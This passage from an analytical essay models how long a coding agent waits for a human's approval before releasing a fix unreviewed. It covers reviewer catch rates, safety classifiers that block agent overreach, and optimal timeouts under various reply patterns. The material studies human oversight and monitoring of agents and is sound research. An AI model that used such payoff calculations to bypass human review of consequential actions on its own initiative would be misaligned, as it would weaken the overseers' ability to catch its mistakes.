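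At a catch rate of 5%, a reply is worth slightly less than acting alone, because wrong refusals lose more value than correct ones save. This result depends on the assumption that e is 3%. If e were 2%, a reply would add only 0.7, and the threshold would be 3.4 per hour.

The 13.6% may not hold for every human reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the study compares its auto mode with the manual approvals that auto mode replaces. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans.

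The kind of question also matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. An engineer deciding whether to release one fix is probably closer to someone reading a plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found a similar divide. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A reviewer's catch rate can therefore be high for code and low for commands.

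People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Over about 40,000 plays, the average player caught 66% of the threats. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. Some players who caught every threat did so partly by refusing everything, which would make e equal to 1.

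Rarity may explain part of the difference between the game and Anthropic's experiment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes earlier research in which people searching images missed far more targets when targets were rare. Trained radiologists and airport security staff showed the same effect. If the effect also applies to approvals, an agent that seldom makes mistakes will get less careful reviews, so q will fall as p falls. The value of a reply would then fall faster with p than the formula with a fixed q implies.

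The testers' results also don't fit the model of human error in the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who occasionally makes the wrong decision, mostly when little is at stake. In their formula, she refuses any harmful action more than half the time, and more often as the harm grows, so no setting of their error parameter produces the testers' catch rate of 13.6%. People who approve prompts out of habit make errors that don't become rarer as the stakes rise.

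The classifier's 89% has some support from other tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a similar reviewer, built by OpenAI for Codex, refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of the real requests that reached it.

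Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In the shop, a reviewer with the classifier's catch rate would leave an expected loss of 5.5 per fix, compared with 43.2 for one with the testers' average rate.

A classifier also changes how long the agent should wait for a person afterwards. Suppose a classifier checks the shop's fix immediately, catching 89% of faulty fixes and wrongly refusing 0.4% of sound ones. If it approves the fix, the chance of a fault falls from 10% to about 1.2%. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake, her veto is then worth only about 6, and the threshold for waiting for her rises from 0.048 to about 0.48 per hour. If the classifier refuses the fix, the chance of a fault is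 about 96%. The agent should then drop the fix unless the engineer is likely to overrule the refusal soon. The threshold for that wait is about 0.51 per hour.

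## Why does a memoryless reply leave only two choices?

If the hazard of a reply stays constant throughout the wait, and so do V, G, r and c, a finite timeout is never better than both stopping at once and waiting indefinitely. The agent therefore only needs to compare those two plans. Below, λ is the constant hazard, so the average reply time is 1/λ.

### Two proofs

The derivative of J has the same sign as the hazard minus the threshold h*. With a constant hazard λ, that sign never changes. If λ is above h*, every extension of the timeout raises J, so the agent should never stop waiting. If λ is below h*, every extension lowers J, so the agent should stop at once.

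The other proof needs no calculus. Suppose that waiting up to five hours is worth more than stopping now. If five hours pass in silence, the remaining wait has the same distribution as it had at the start, and the payoffs and costs are the same too. The agent is back in its original position, where waiting up to five hours was better than stopping. A ten-hour timeout must then beat a five-hour one, a fifteen-hour timeout must beat that, and so on. For any timeout τ,

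J(2τ) = J(τ) + e^(−(λ+r)τ) [J(τ) − G],

so doubling a timeout that is better than stopping always improves it.

This argument requires the agent's whole situation to be unchanged by silence, and a constant hazard alone doesn't guarantee that. The model in Wang and colleagues has a human who is free in each period with the same probability, so the expected wait never shrinks. But silence can still change the situation of an agent that searches old records in the meantime. In one of their examples, where the human is free half the time, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. After that nothing changes from one period to the next, and the agent just waits for as long as it takes. (In their model it cannot finish the task without the missing information.)

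### The value of waiting indefinitely

With a memoryless reply, the expected discounted value of the answer is λV/(λ + r), and the expected discounted waiting cost is c/(λ + r). Waiting indefinitely is therefore worth

J(∞) = (λV − c)/(λ + r).

If the shop's engineer takes 10 hours to reply on average, λ is 0.1 and J(∞) is (9 − 2)/0.11 = 63.6, which is more than the 40 from releasing the fix at once. If she takes 30 hours on average, J(∞) is 23.1, and the agent should release the fix at once.

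The value of a finite timeout is a weighted average of these two payoffs:

J(τ) = (1 − e^(−(λ+r)τ)) J(∞) + e^(−(λ+r)τ) G.

As τ grows, the weight moves steadily from G to J(∞). The table shows this for three average reply times.

| Timeout | 10 hours on average | 20.8 hours on average | 30 hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 5 hours | 50.0 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| 10 hours | 55.8 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
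| 24 hours | 61.9 | 40.0 | 29.1 |
| Wait indefinitely | 63.6 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

An agent that waits indefinitely will rarely wait very long. If replies take 10 hours on average, the chance of hearing nothing for two days is under 1%. An agent that does wait two days will have lost 96 by waiting, which is more than any reply is worth. It should still keep waiting, because waiting from then on is still worth 63.6, while releasing the fix is worth 40. In practice, two days of silence would be a reason to doubt the 10-hour average, but here the agent knows the rate.

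A small change in the risk can switch the agent from not waiting at all to waiting indefinitely. Suppose the engineer takes 30 hours on average to reply. If the chance of a fault is 0.1, the agent should release the fix at once. If the chance is 0.2, G is zero and V is 80, so waiting indefinitely is worth 15.4 and the agent should do that instead.

### When every timeout is equally good

At an average reply time of 20.8 hours, λ equals the threshold of 0.048. Each hour of waiting then gains as much as it loses on average, and every timeout is worth 40.

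*A Note on Walking Versus Waiting* describes the same case for a traveller whose bus is equally likely to arrive in the next minute however long she has waited. If riding saves 20 minutes and the average wait is 20 minutes, her average journey time is the same whether she walks at once, waits a while and then walks, or waits for the bus. If the average wait is shorter, she should wait for the bus, and if it is longer, she should walk at once.

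The plans have equal averages but very different outcomes. An agent that releases every fix immediately causes some damage, while one that always waits for a perfect reviewer causes none but delays the fixes. A shop that especially dislikes damage would therefore prefer to wait.

Near this point, a small error in estimating the reply rate can change the agent's plan completely but reduces its payoff only slightly. If the agent believes the average reply time is 20 hours when it is really 22, it will wait indefinitely when it should release the fix, and it will get 37.7 instead of 40. A larger error is much worse. If the agent believes the average is 10 hours when it is really 30, it will get 23.1 instead of 40.

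### Lemma 1 of Scerri and colleagues

Scerri and colleagues reached a version of this result in their model for Electric Elves, a system of software assistants. Their Lemma 1 gives a condition under which an agent that has handed a decision to a human should eventually take it back. They conclude that if replies are memoryless and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the human indefinitely.

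Let W(t) be the total waiting cost up to time t, f(t) the probability density of the reply time, and D a deadline after which no more waiting costs build up. Their model has no discounting. In the terms used here, the printed condition for taking the decision back is that, at some time t before D,

∫ₜ^D f(u)W(u) du − W(t) > V − G.

The left side is meant to be the expected cost of waiting from t onwards, and the right side is what the human's answer would add. But f(u) is the density of a reply at u as seen from the moment of the request. An agent deciding at time t already knows that no reply has come, so the density must be divided by S(t), the probability of that silence. The integral also leaves out replies that come after the deadline, when the waiting cost has reached its maximum W(D). Scerri and colleagues do include those replies in their formula for the value of leaving a decision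 with the human. The corrected condition is

[∫ₜ^D f(u)W(u) du + S(D)W(D)] / S(t) − W(t) > V − G.

The shop example shows the mistake. With an average reply time of 10 hours, a waiting cost of 2 per hour and no deadline, the expected cost of the remaining wait is 20 at every moment, because the agent always has 10 more hours to wait on average. The printed left side also starts at 20 but falls to −5.3 after 10 hours, even though the cost of waiting longer cannot be negative.

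The conclusion about memoryless replies survives the correction. If c(u) is the waiting cost per hour at time u, integration by parts turns the corrected left side into

∫ₜ^D c(u)S(u)/S(t) du,

which is the hourly cost weighted by the chance that the agent is still waiting. With a constant hazard and a constant cost this equals c/λ, however long the agent has waited. If the hourly cost falls over time, the integral can only shrink. So if leaving the decision with the human was better than taking it back at the start, it remains better.

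As Scerri and colleagues word that last condition, the human must originally have been given control, but handing over the decision must also have been right. If the engineer averages 30 hours, c/λ is 60, more than the 50 her answer would add. An agent that had handed her the decision by mistake should take it back immediately, even though its waiting costs aren't accelerating.

### Waiting costs that rise

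Mandelbaum and Shimkin found the all-or-nothing result for callers on hold, and it made them doubt their model. They assumed that callers choose the best time to hang up, that a given caller dislikes every minute of waiting equally, and that call lengths are memoryless. In equilibrium, callers who dislike waiting enough relative to how much they value the service hang up as soon as they learn they must wait, and everyone else stays until served. Because nobody leaves midway, the hazard of an answer remains constant for those who stay.

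Real callers do hang up partway through a wait. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T studies in which 44% of callers hung up when an operator took 15 seconds to answer and 69% when it took 30. They suggest that this may be because waiting has two costs. The value of the caller's time, which they equate with what she would pay someone else to wait for her, grows roughly in proportion to the wait. Her impatience may grow faster. An agent need not be impatient, but its waiting costs can still rise if more and more work comes to depend on its answer.

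Suppose the shop's waiting cost starts at 2 per hour and rises by 0.2 each hour, so that c(t) = 2 + 0.2t. With an average reply time of 10 hours, the expected gain per hour of waiting is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The expected loss per hour is 0.4 from discounting plus c(t). The agent should stop when the two are equal:

5 = 0.4 + 2 + 0.2t, so t = 13 hours.

This timeout is worth 51.1, compared with 40 for releasing the fix at once and 47.1 for waiting indefinitely. Neither proof applies any longer. The threshold is now 0.048 + 0.004t, so it starts below the constant hazard and rises above it. An agent that has waited 13 hours is also no longer in the same position as when it started, because its next hour of waiting loses more than twice as much value as its first.

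Rising costs produce a timeout only if they get high enough, which here means 4.6 per hour. If they levelled off at 4, the hazard would stay above the threshold and the agent should wait indefinitely.

When the hourly cost of waiting rises over time, the agent should wait longer for someone who replies faster. In this example the best timeout is 250λ − 12 hours, or zero if that is negative, where λ is the hourly reply rate. The timeout is under 5 hours for an engineer who averages 15 hours to reply and 113 hours for one who averages 2, although the agent would almost never have to wait that long. A timeout set as a fixed multiple of the average reply time would make the agent wait longer for the slower engineer.

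In this example, an agent using the printed version of Lemma 1 would wrongly wait forever, because the left side of the printed condition starts at 40 and falls, so it never reaches 50. Without discounting, the correct expected cost of the remaining wait is 40 + 2t, which exceeds 50 after five hours, so any timeout longer than five hours is better than waiting indefinitely. The corrected condition shows only that some timeouts are better than none. Comparing the hazard with the threshold gives the best timeout, which is 15 hours.

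Scerri and colleagues also work out the value of a timeout for memoryless replies when the total waiting cost grows exponentially, as W(t) = ωe^(ωt). Setting the derivative of their formula to zero gives a best timeout of

τ = (1/ω) ln(λ(V − G)/ω²),

provided that this is positive and comes before the deadline. Halving the reply rate shortens the timeout by (ln 2)/ω. If ω is 0.1 per minute, that is about seven minutes, whether the original timeout was ten minutes or an hour.

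Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, returned to the callers with costs that could rise in this way. Callers now hung up partway through the wait, even though the hazard of an answer never fell. Their general rule allows the value of the service to change too. A caller can do best by hanging up partway only at a moment when the hazard equals the current cost per minute divided by the current value of being served. The corresponding threshold for the agent is

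h*(t) = (rG + c(t))/(V(t) − G).

### Deadlines and replies that lose value

A reply may become less useful as the agent waits. For example, other engineers may keep changing the shop's code, so an answer about the original fix applies less and less to what the agent would release. Suppose the gain from a reply, V − G, starts at 50 and shrinks continuously at 5% per hour, while the payoff from releasing the fix stays at 40. With a hazard of 0.1 and a loss of 2.4 per hour, waiting is worthwhile only while the gain is above 24. The gain falls to that level after about 14.7 hours, and the agent should then stop waiting.

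If V and G fade together, the effect is usually negligible. In the earlier case, the 1% discount rate combines a 0.6% chance per hour that the opportunity lapses with a 0.4% hourly loss in the fix's value. Treating both as discounting also discounts the waiting cost, but that cost doesn't fall when the fix loses value. If the waiting cost stays at 2 while the payoffs fade, the best timeout is about 208 hours instead of infinity. With an average reply time of 10 hours, the chance of waiting that long is about one in a billion.

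A fixed deadline matters more. Suppose the fix is for a sale in 24 hours, and after that neither a reply nor a release is worth anything. If the engineer takes 10 hours to reply on average, the hazard stays above the threshold until the deadline, so the agent should wait until the last moment and then release the fix if she hasn't replied. This plan is worth 61.9, compared with 59.1 if the agent lets the deadline pass without releasing it. If she takes 30 hours on average, the agent should still release the fix at once. The agent still has only two plans to compare, but the longer one now ends at the deadline.

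A constant risk that the opportunity will lapse only raises r, so the choice is still between stopping at once and waiting indefinitely.

In the model of Scerri and colleagues, waiting costs stop building up after the deadline. Suppose the shop's waiting cost drops to zero after eight hours because the blocked team has moved on to other work. The threshold then falls from 0.048 to 0.008. With an engineer who averages 30 hours, waiting loses more than it gains in each of the first eight hours, but gains more than it loses in every later hour. Waiting indefinitely is now worth 55.7, so the agent should wait, whereas it should release the fix at once if the cost continues past eight hours.

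### A different measure of success

All of this assumes the agent wants the highest expected payoff. Fujiwara and Iwama use another measure in *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems* and get a finite timeout from a constant hazard. In the ski-rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 per outing or buy them for s, without knowing how many times she will ski. Renting corresponds to waiting, buying corresponds to acting without a reply, and the end of her skiing corresponds to the reply.

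If her skiing ends at a constant hazard λ, the skier again minimises her expected cost by renting for as long as she skis if the expected number of outings, 1/λ, is below s, and by buying at once if it is above. Fujiwara and Iwama instead minimise the average ratio of what she pays to what she would have paid had she known the number of outings in advance. Under this criterion, she should still keep renting if 1/λ is at most s, but if it is larger, she should rent about s²λ times and then buy.

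With s = 10 and an average of 20 outings, she would rent about five times before buying, which costs her about 12.2 on average, compared with 10 for buying at once. Delaying improves the ratio because if she buys at once and then skis only once, she has paid ten times what she needed to. After five outings that can no longer happen, since even with perfect foresight she would have paid at least 5. Her past outings therefore affect her decision even though they don't help predict how much longer she will ski.

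## What if a reply becomes more likely later?

A reply can become more likely as the wait goes on. If an engineer goes through all open requests once every 30 hours, each hour without a reply brings the next round closer, so the hazard rises. In *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, Morton treats this as the usual case for someone waiting for a bus. Deadlines may have a similar effect. *How people react to a deadline* presents models of conference registration in which people put off paying the fee until close to the deadline. The models predict that this tendency is weaker when less is at stake.

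Mandelbaum and Shimkin are less sure that people expect a rising hazard. In their model of callers on hold, the hazard of an answer rises as long as other callers may still hang up. They doubt that real callers expect this, since a caller would have to grow more optimistic the longer she waited. But they point out that if waits have a typical length, the hazard should rise at least until a caller has waited that long.

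### Two choices again

If the hazard starts below the threshold h* and later rises above it, J falls until the crossing and rises afterwards. The crossing is therefore the worst timeout, and the agent should either stop at once or wait indefinitely. If the hazard is above h* from the start, the agent should wait indefinitely, and if it never reaches h*, the agent should stop at once.

These are the same two plans as for a memoryless reply, but comparing the current hazard with h* no longer settles which is better. The agent has to work out what waiting indefinitely is worth. A reply at time T is worth Ve^(−rT) at the moment of the request, and the waiting costs up to T add up to c(1 − e^(−rT))/r after discounting. Averaging over T gives

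J(∞) = V·E[e^(−rT)] − c(1 − E[e^(−rT)])/r.

The agent should wait if this is more than G. Rearranging, it should wait if

E[e^(−rT)] > (rG + c)/(rV + c).

The left side is the average fraction of a payoff's value that remains when the reply comes. For the shop, the right side is 2.4/2.9, or 0.828.

If a reply were certain to come at a known time, the shop's agent should wait up to 18.9 hours for it. If the reply time is memoryless, the agent should wait if the average is below 20.8 hours. This limit is higher because, with discounting, each extra hour of waiting does less harm than the one before, so very early replies help more than very late ones hurt. Without discounting, only the average reply time would matter, and the agent would wait if c times that average was less than V − G, which means an average below 25 hours.

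### A reply due within a fixed time

Suppose the engineer goes through all open requests once every 30 hours, and the agent doesn't know when she last did so. The reply is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 30 hours, so the hazard after t hours without a reply is 1/(30 − t). The hazard starts at 0.033, below the threshold of 0.048, and rises above it after about 9 hours.

For a reply time spread evenly between zero and M hours, E[e^(−rT)] is (1 − e^(−rM))/(rM). If the engineer's rounds are 30 hours apart (M = 30), this is 0.864 and waiting is worth 50.5, compared with 40 for releasing the fix at once. If the rounds are 60 hours apart, the expectation falls to 0.752 and waiting is worth 18.1, so the agent should release the fix at once. The two plans are equally good when the rounds are about 39 hours apart.

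| Timeout | Reply within 30 hours | Reply within 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 hours | 36.8 | 27.0 |
| 20 hours | 40.7 | 18.6 |
| 30 hours | 50.5 | 14.2 |
| 40 hours | 50.5 | 13.0 |
| Wait until the reply | 50.5 | 18.1 |

With a 30-hour limit, the worst timeout is about 9 hours, at the crossing, and its value is 36.7. Any timeout shorter than about 19 hours is worse than not waiting at all.

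With a 60-hour limit, the agent should not start waiting, but if it has already waited 21 hours by mistake, it should keep waiting. The reply must then come within 39 hours, and waiting for it is worth slightly more than releasing the fix.

A deadline can cut off the hours that make waiting worthwhile. Suppose the fix is for a sale that starts 15 hours after the request and is worth nothing once the sale starts. If the reply is equally likely at any moment in the next 30 hours, waiting until the sale and then releasing the fix is worth 37.9, so the agent should release it at once. If the sale starts after 24 hours, the same plan is worth 44.0. *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue* (Sherzer and Kerner, 2017) describes an earlier model by Hassin and Haviv with this pattern, in which service is worth nothing to a customer after a fixed time and customers either leave on arrival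 or stay until that time.

They also describe a model by Haviv and Ritov in which both the hazard and the cost per minute of waiting rise, so customers can do best by leaving partway through the wait. For the shop, suppose the waiting cost again rises by 0.2 each hour, while the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.002 each hour. The expected gain from waiting is 5 + 0.1t per hour and the loss is 2.4 + 0.2t, so the agent should stop waiting after 26 hours, twice as long as if the hazard had stayed at 0.1. If the hazard grew by 0.004 or more each hour, the gain would always exceed the loss and the agent should never stop waiting.

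### Morton's three cases

A traveller who knows how often buses run, but not when the last one left, faces the same kind of wait. Morton's answer depends on how the interval between buses compares with the time she would save by riding instead of walking. If riding saves 20 minutes, the cases are:

- **Buses less than 20 minutes apart.** She should wait. The hazard is above the threshold from the start, so every extra minute she is prepared to wait shortens her average journey.
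- **Buses 20 to 40 minutes apart.** She should still wait, although the hazard starts below the threshold. The worst time to give up is the interval minus 20 minutes.
- **Buses more than 40 minutes apart.** She should walk at once.

At exactly 40 minutes, walking and waiting are equally good. Morton points out that if the traveler chooses to wait, she should not give up later and walk. With a 30-minute walk and a 10-minute ride, walking and waiting both take 30 minutes on average, but a plan to give up after 20 minutes averages 35.

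The limits for the shop's agent are similar. It should wait if the engineer's rounds are less than 39 hours apart. If they are less than 21 hours apart, the hazard is above the threshold from the start. Discounting makes the larger limit slightly less than twice the smaller one.

These cases depend on the buses running at regular intervals. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (2020) explains that when the intervals are irregular, the average wait is longer than half the average interval. Suppose the intervals alternate between 10 and 50 minutes. A traveller has a five in six chance of arriving during a long interval, so her average wait is about 22 minutes, rather than the 15 she would expect if a bus came every 30 minutes. If riding saves her 20 minutes over walking, she should walk.

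If the hazard never falls and isn't always zero, the bus is also certain to come eventually. In the paper by Chen and colleagues, a traveller waits for a bus, then learns that none are running because it is a holiday. Someone who thinks this possible should become less hopeful the longer she waits, so her hazard may fall.

People adjust how long they wait to the pattern of delays. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* describes an experiment in which participants waited for rewards under two patterns. Delays were either spread evenly over a range or heavy-tailed, meaning very long delays were more common than with any constant hazard. At any given moment, participants were about three times as likely to quit under the heavy-tailed delays as under the evenly spread ones. This fits the theory, since evenly spread delays give a reason to stay. But the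 heavy-tailed setting also offered a higher rate of reward, so participants may have quit sooner because they had more to gain by moving on.

### Nights and weekends

The chance of a reply can also vanish and return, as when reviewers go home for the night. Suppose nobody can reply for the next g hours, and after that the hazard is a steady 0.2 per hour. Once replies resume, waiting is worth (0.2 × 90 − 2)/0.21 = 76.2. At the start of the gap, it is worth

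76.2e^(−rg) − (c/r)(1 − e^(−rg)),

which is above 40 for gaps of up to about 14 hours.

The agent should therefore wait through a 12-hour night, from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., when waiting is worth 45.0. It should not wait through the 60-hour gap from Friday evening to Monday morning, when waiting is worth −48.4. If the only engineer works from nine to five, however, the overnight gap is 16 hours and waiting is worth 35.4, so the agent should release the fix when she leaves.

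Giving up during the gap is always a mistake. If an agent waits through the 12-hour night and releases the fix just before 8 a.m., that plan is worth only 12.9 at the start of the night.

The longest gap worth crossing depends on how quickly people reply afterwards:

| Average reply time after the gap | Longest gap worth crossing |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9.4 hours |
| 5 hours | 14.0 hours |
| 2 hours | 16.9 hours |
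| Immediate | 18.9 hours |

The calculation assumes there is only one gap. If each day has a 12-hour night, the agent may have to wait through several nights, so at the start of a night the value of waiting falls from 45.0 to 42.6. The longest nightly gap worth waiting through is then just under 13 hours.

The waiting cost matters even more, because the people whose work is blocked may go home too. If the waiting cost is zero while they are away, the only loss is from discounting, and the longest gap worth waiting through rises from 14 hours to 64. Waiting through the weekend is then worth 41.8, slightly more than releasing the fix on Friday evening.

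An agent that would otherwise drop the fix can also wait longer. If the chance of a fault is 0.2, stopping is worth zero, and the agent should wait through a gap of up to 29 hours even at the full waiting cost. If waiting costs nothing during the gap, the agent should wait through it however long it is.

Morton gives a similar example with buses. A traveller reaches the stop one minute after a bus was due, and buses sometimes run up to five minutes late. The chance that the late bus will appear falls over the next four minutes, and then no bus will come until the next scheduled one. If buses are infrequent, she may do best to wait those four minutes and walk if the late bus hasn't come. But if the next scheduled bus will come within about the time she would save by riding, she should keep waiting.

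### Why a low hazard now is not enough to stop

The hazard during a night is zero, and yet the agent should sometimes wait. Adding up the derivative of J shows why:

J(τ) − G = (V − G) ∫₀^τ e^(−rt) S(t)[h(t) − h*] dt.

Waiting until a timeout is better than stopping at once if the average hazard up to that timeout is above h*. This average weights each moment by the discounted chance that the agent is still waiting. For a reply due within 30 hours, the hazard starts at 0.033, but the average over the whole wait is 0.063. For a reply due within 60 hours, the average is 0.030. For the 12-hour night, it is 0.054, so the hours after 8 a.m. make up for the hours before.

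Computer scientists use the same kind of average to decide which job a server should run when the jobs' lengths are unknown. In *On the Gittins index in the M/G/1 queue*, Aalto, Ayesta and Righter divide the chance that a job will finish within a given stretch of running time by the expected time the server will spend on it during that stretch. The highest value over all possible stretches is the job's Gittins index. For a very short stretch, the ratio is the current hazard, so the index is never below the hazard but can be far above it.

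*Optimal Scheduling and Exact Response Time Analysis for Multistage Jobs* (Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2018) connects the index to a game that closely resembles the agent's problem. A player loses 1 per unit of time while a job runs, collects a reward if it finishes, and can give up at any moment. The player should continue if the reward multiplied by the index is more than 1. For the shop's agent without discounting, the reward is V − G = 50 and each hour of waiting loses 2, so the agent should wait if the index is above 2/50 = 0.04 per hour.

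Aalto and colleagues also prove that once the server starts the stretch with the highest ratio, the index stays at or above its starting value until the stretch ends. Morton's advice against giving up midway therefore applies to hazards of any shape. If a later period makes it worthwhile to start waiting, the agent should keep waiting at least through that period.

Committing to a long wait can be right even while the hazard is still falling. Aalto and colleagues analyze a job that takes at most 20 units of time, with a hazard that falls until 11.1 and then rises. From about 7.7 onwards, the stretch with the highest ratio runs to the end. The hazard will fall for another 3.4 units, but the certainty of finishing by 20 already outweighs that.

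Scully and Terenin's *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains the index through a choice between two boxes with unknown contents. Someone has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 for each box she opens, keeping only the best prize. One box has an even chance of containing 14, and the other has a one in five chance of containing 18. If she could open only one, the box that might contain 14 would be better. But because she can open the other if the first is empty, she should start with the box that might contain 18, which gives 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

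Scully and Terenin find the right order without trying every plan by calculating how large a prize already in hand would make each box not worth opening. That prize is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so she should start with the second. The corresponding number for the shop's agent is the stopping payoff at which it should no longer wait, which is 50.5 if the reply is due within 30 hours. An agent that considered only the initial hazard of 0.033 would stop for any payoff above 23.1.

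### When the hazard rises and falls repeatedly

If the hazard crosses h* many times, the best plan is to stop at once, to stop at one of the moments when the hazard falls below h*, or to wait indefinitely, so the agent needs to compare only these options.

Suppose the shop's engineers answer requests from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, with a hazard of 0.2 per hour, and the agent asks at 2 p.m. on Thursday. The hazard drops to zero at eight each evening, so those are the candidates:

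| Timeout | Value at the time of the request |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40.0 |
| Thursday, 8 p.m. | 65.9 |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | 66.6 |
| Monday, 8 p.m. | 64.8 |
| Wait indefinitely | 64.8 |

The best plan is to wait through Thursday night and release the fix on Friday evening if nobody has replied. The later timeouts have similar values because there is a 97% chance of a reply by then. But if the agent is still waiting on Friday evening, releasing the fix is worth 40, while waiting through the weekend is worth about −50.

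The agent can find this plan by working backwards, without valuing every candidate. Waiting through a gap of more than 19 hours would not be worthwhile even if a reply came immediately afterwards, so the agent can ignore every timeout after the start of the weekend. It should therefore stop on Friday evening. On Thursday evening, waiting through the night and stopping on Friday is worth 42.4, compared with 40 for releasing the fix, so it should wait. It should also wait at 2 p.m. on Thursday, when engineers are at work.

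The best timeout in hours depends on when the agent asks. If it asks at 2 p.m. on Thursday, it should wait 30 hours. If it asks at 7 p.m. on Friday, it should wait one hour, and if it asks at noon on Saturday, it should release the fix immediately.

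## When does a falling chance of reply justify a finite timeout?

A hazard that only falls can cross the threshold h* at most once, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead, unlike when a night or weekend interrupts replies. It should wait while the hazard is above h* and stop once the hazard is below it.

Suppose each request at the shop goes to one of two engineers with equal probability, and the agent can't see which. Each engineer replies at a constant rate. At first the hazard is the average of the two rates. As the silence lengthens, it becomes more likely that the slower engineer has the request, so the hazard falls towards the slower rate. The best plan depends on where the hazard starts and where it levels off:

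| Faster rate per hour | Slower rate per hour | Initial hazard | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.53 | Wait indefinitely | 67.9 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | Stop after 5.0 hours | 62.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.045 | Stop at once | 40.0 |

If the slower engineer's rate is 0.06, the hazard levels off above the threshold of 0.048, so even an agent that is certain the slower engineer has the request should keep waiting. If that rate is 0.04, the hazard falls below the threshold after five hours, when there is less than a 1% chance that the faster engineer has the request. Raising the slower engineer's average reply time from 17 hours to 25 therefore shortens the best timeout from infinity to five hours. If the two engineers' rates are 0.06 and 0.03, the hazard starts below the threshold and the agent should release the fix at once, although it should wait indefinitely if it knows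 that the faster engineer has the request.

In the middle case, an agent that knew which engineer had the request would wait indefinitely for the faster one and release the fix at once if it had the slower one. This policy is worth 63.6 on average, only about 1 more than the five-hour timeout.

### Why the hazard falls

The hazard in this example falls only because the slower engineer's requests make up a growing share of those still open. Neither engineer becomes less likely to reply as time passes. In 1963, the statistician Frank Proschan gave the same explanation for air-conditioning failures in a fleet of aircraft. The pooled records showed a falling hazard of failure even though each aircraft's own hazard was roughly constant.

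The same thing happens with any mixture of constant rates. If λ is the unknown rate, the hazard at time t is the average of λ among the requests still open at t. Differentiating that average gives

h′(t) = −Var(λ | no reply by t).

A variance can't be negative, so the hazard never rises. It falls fastest when the agent is most uncertain about the rate and stays constant only if the agent knows the rate.

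A single person's hazard can fall too, for example if newer messages push a request down her inbox. The best timeout depends only on the hazard, not on why it falls. The reason matters when the agent can do something other than wait, such as send a reminder.

### An unknown reply rate

Now suppose the request goes to a new engineer whose reply rate could be any positive number. A convenient way to describe the agent's uncertainty is a gamma distribution, in which the density of λ is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). Its average is a/b. Roughly speaking, it describes the beliefs of an agent that has seen a replies in b hours of waiting. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the chance of silence up to time t, and the hazard follows from it:

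S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a, h(t) = a/(b + t).

Each further hour of silence adds an hour to the waiting time in the denominator and no reply to the numerator. The hazard falls to h* at

τ = a/h* − b.

With a = 1 and b = 10, the hazard starts at 0.1 and the best timeout is 1/0.048 − 10 = 10.8 hours. This plan is worth 48.2, compared with 40 for releasing the fix at once and 31.6 for waiting indefinitely. An agent that knew the rate was 0.1 would start with the same hazard but should wait indefinitely, which would be worth 63.6.

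More experience with the same engineer lengthens the timeout, because a long silence changes the agent's estimate less when the record is longer. If the agent has seen ten replies in 100 hours of waiting, its average estimate is still 0.1 replies per hour, but the timeout is 108 hours instead of 10.8. An agent can therefore be right to give up on a new colleague after half a day but wait several days for a familiar one, even though it expects the same reply rate from both.

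### When a reply may never come

Some requests never get an answer, because the engineer has forgotten the message, never saw it or has left the company. Let z be the probability that a request never gets an answer, and suppose the engineer otherwise replies at a constant rate λ. The hazard is then λ times the probability, given the silence so far, that she will answer at all.

If she replies at 0.125 per hour, the agent should stop when the probability that she will ever answer has fallen to h*/λ = 0.048/0.125, or 38%. The initial value of z determines only how long that takes:

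τ = (1/λ) ln[(1 − z)(λ − h*)/(zh*)].

With z = 0.2, this is 14.9 hours. The table compares the best timeout with waiting indefinitely for several values of z.

| Chance of no reply ever | Best timeout | Value of that timeout | Value of waiting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.5 hours | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| 5% | 27.3 hours | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| 20% | 14.9 hours | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3.8 hours | 41.2 | −65.7 |

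Above about 62%, the agent should release the fix at once.

An agent that learns only from answered requests will not see the chance of a reply fall. If it discarded the unanswered fifth of its log, it would see replies arriving at a steady 0.125 per hour and conclude that it should wait indefinitely. Waiting indefinitely is actually worth 14.8, compared with 40 for not waiting at all. If the chance of no reply were 1%, the same mistake would lower the agent's payoff by only 1.5, because the agent would rarely still be waiting at the best timeout.

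### Heavy-tailed reply times

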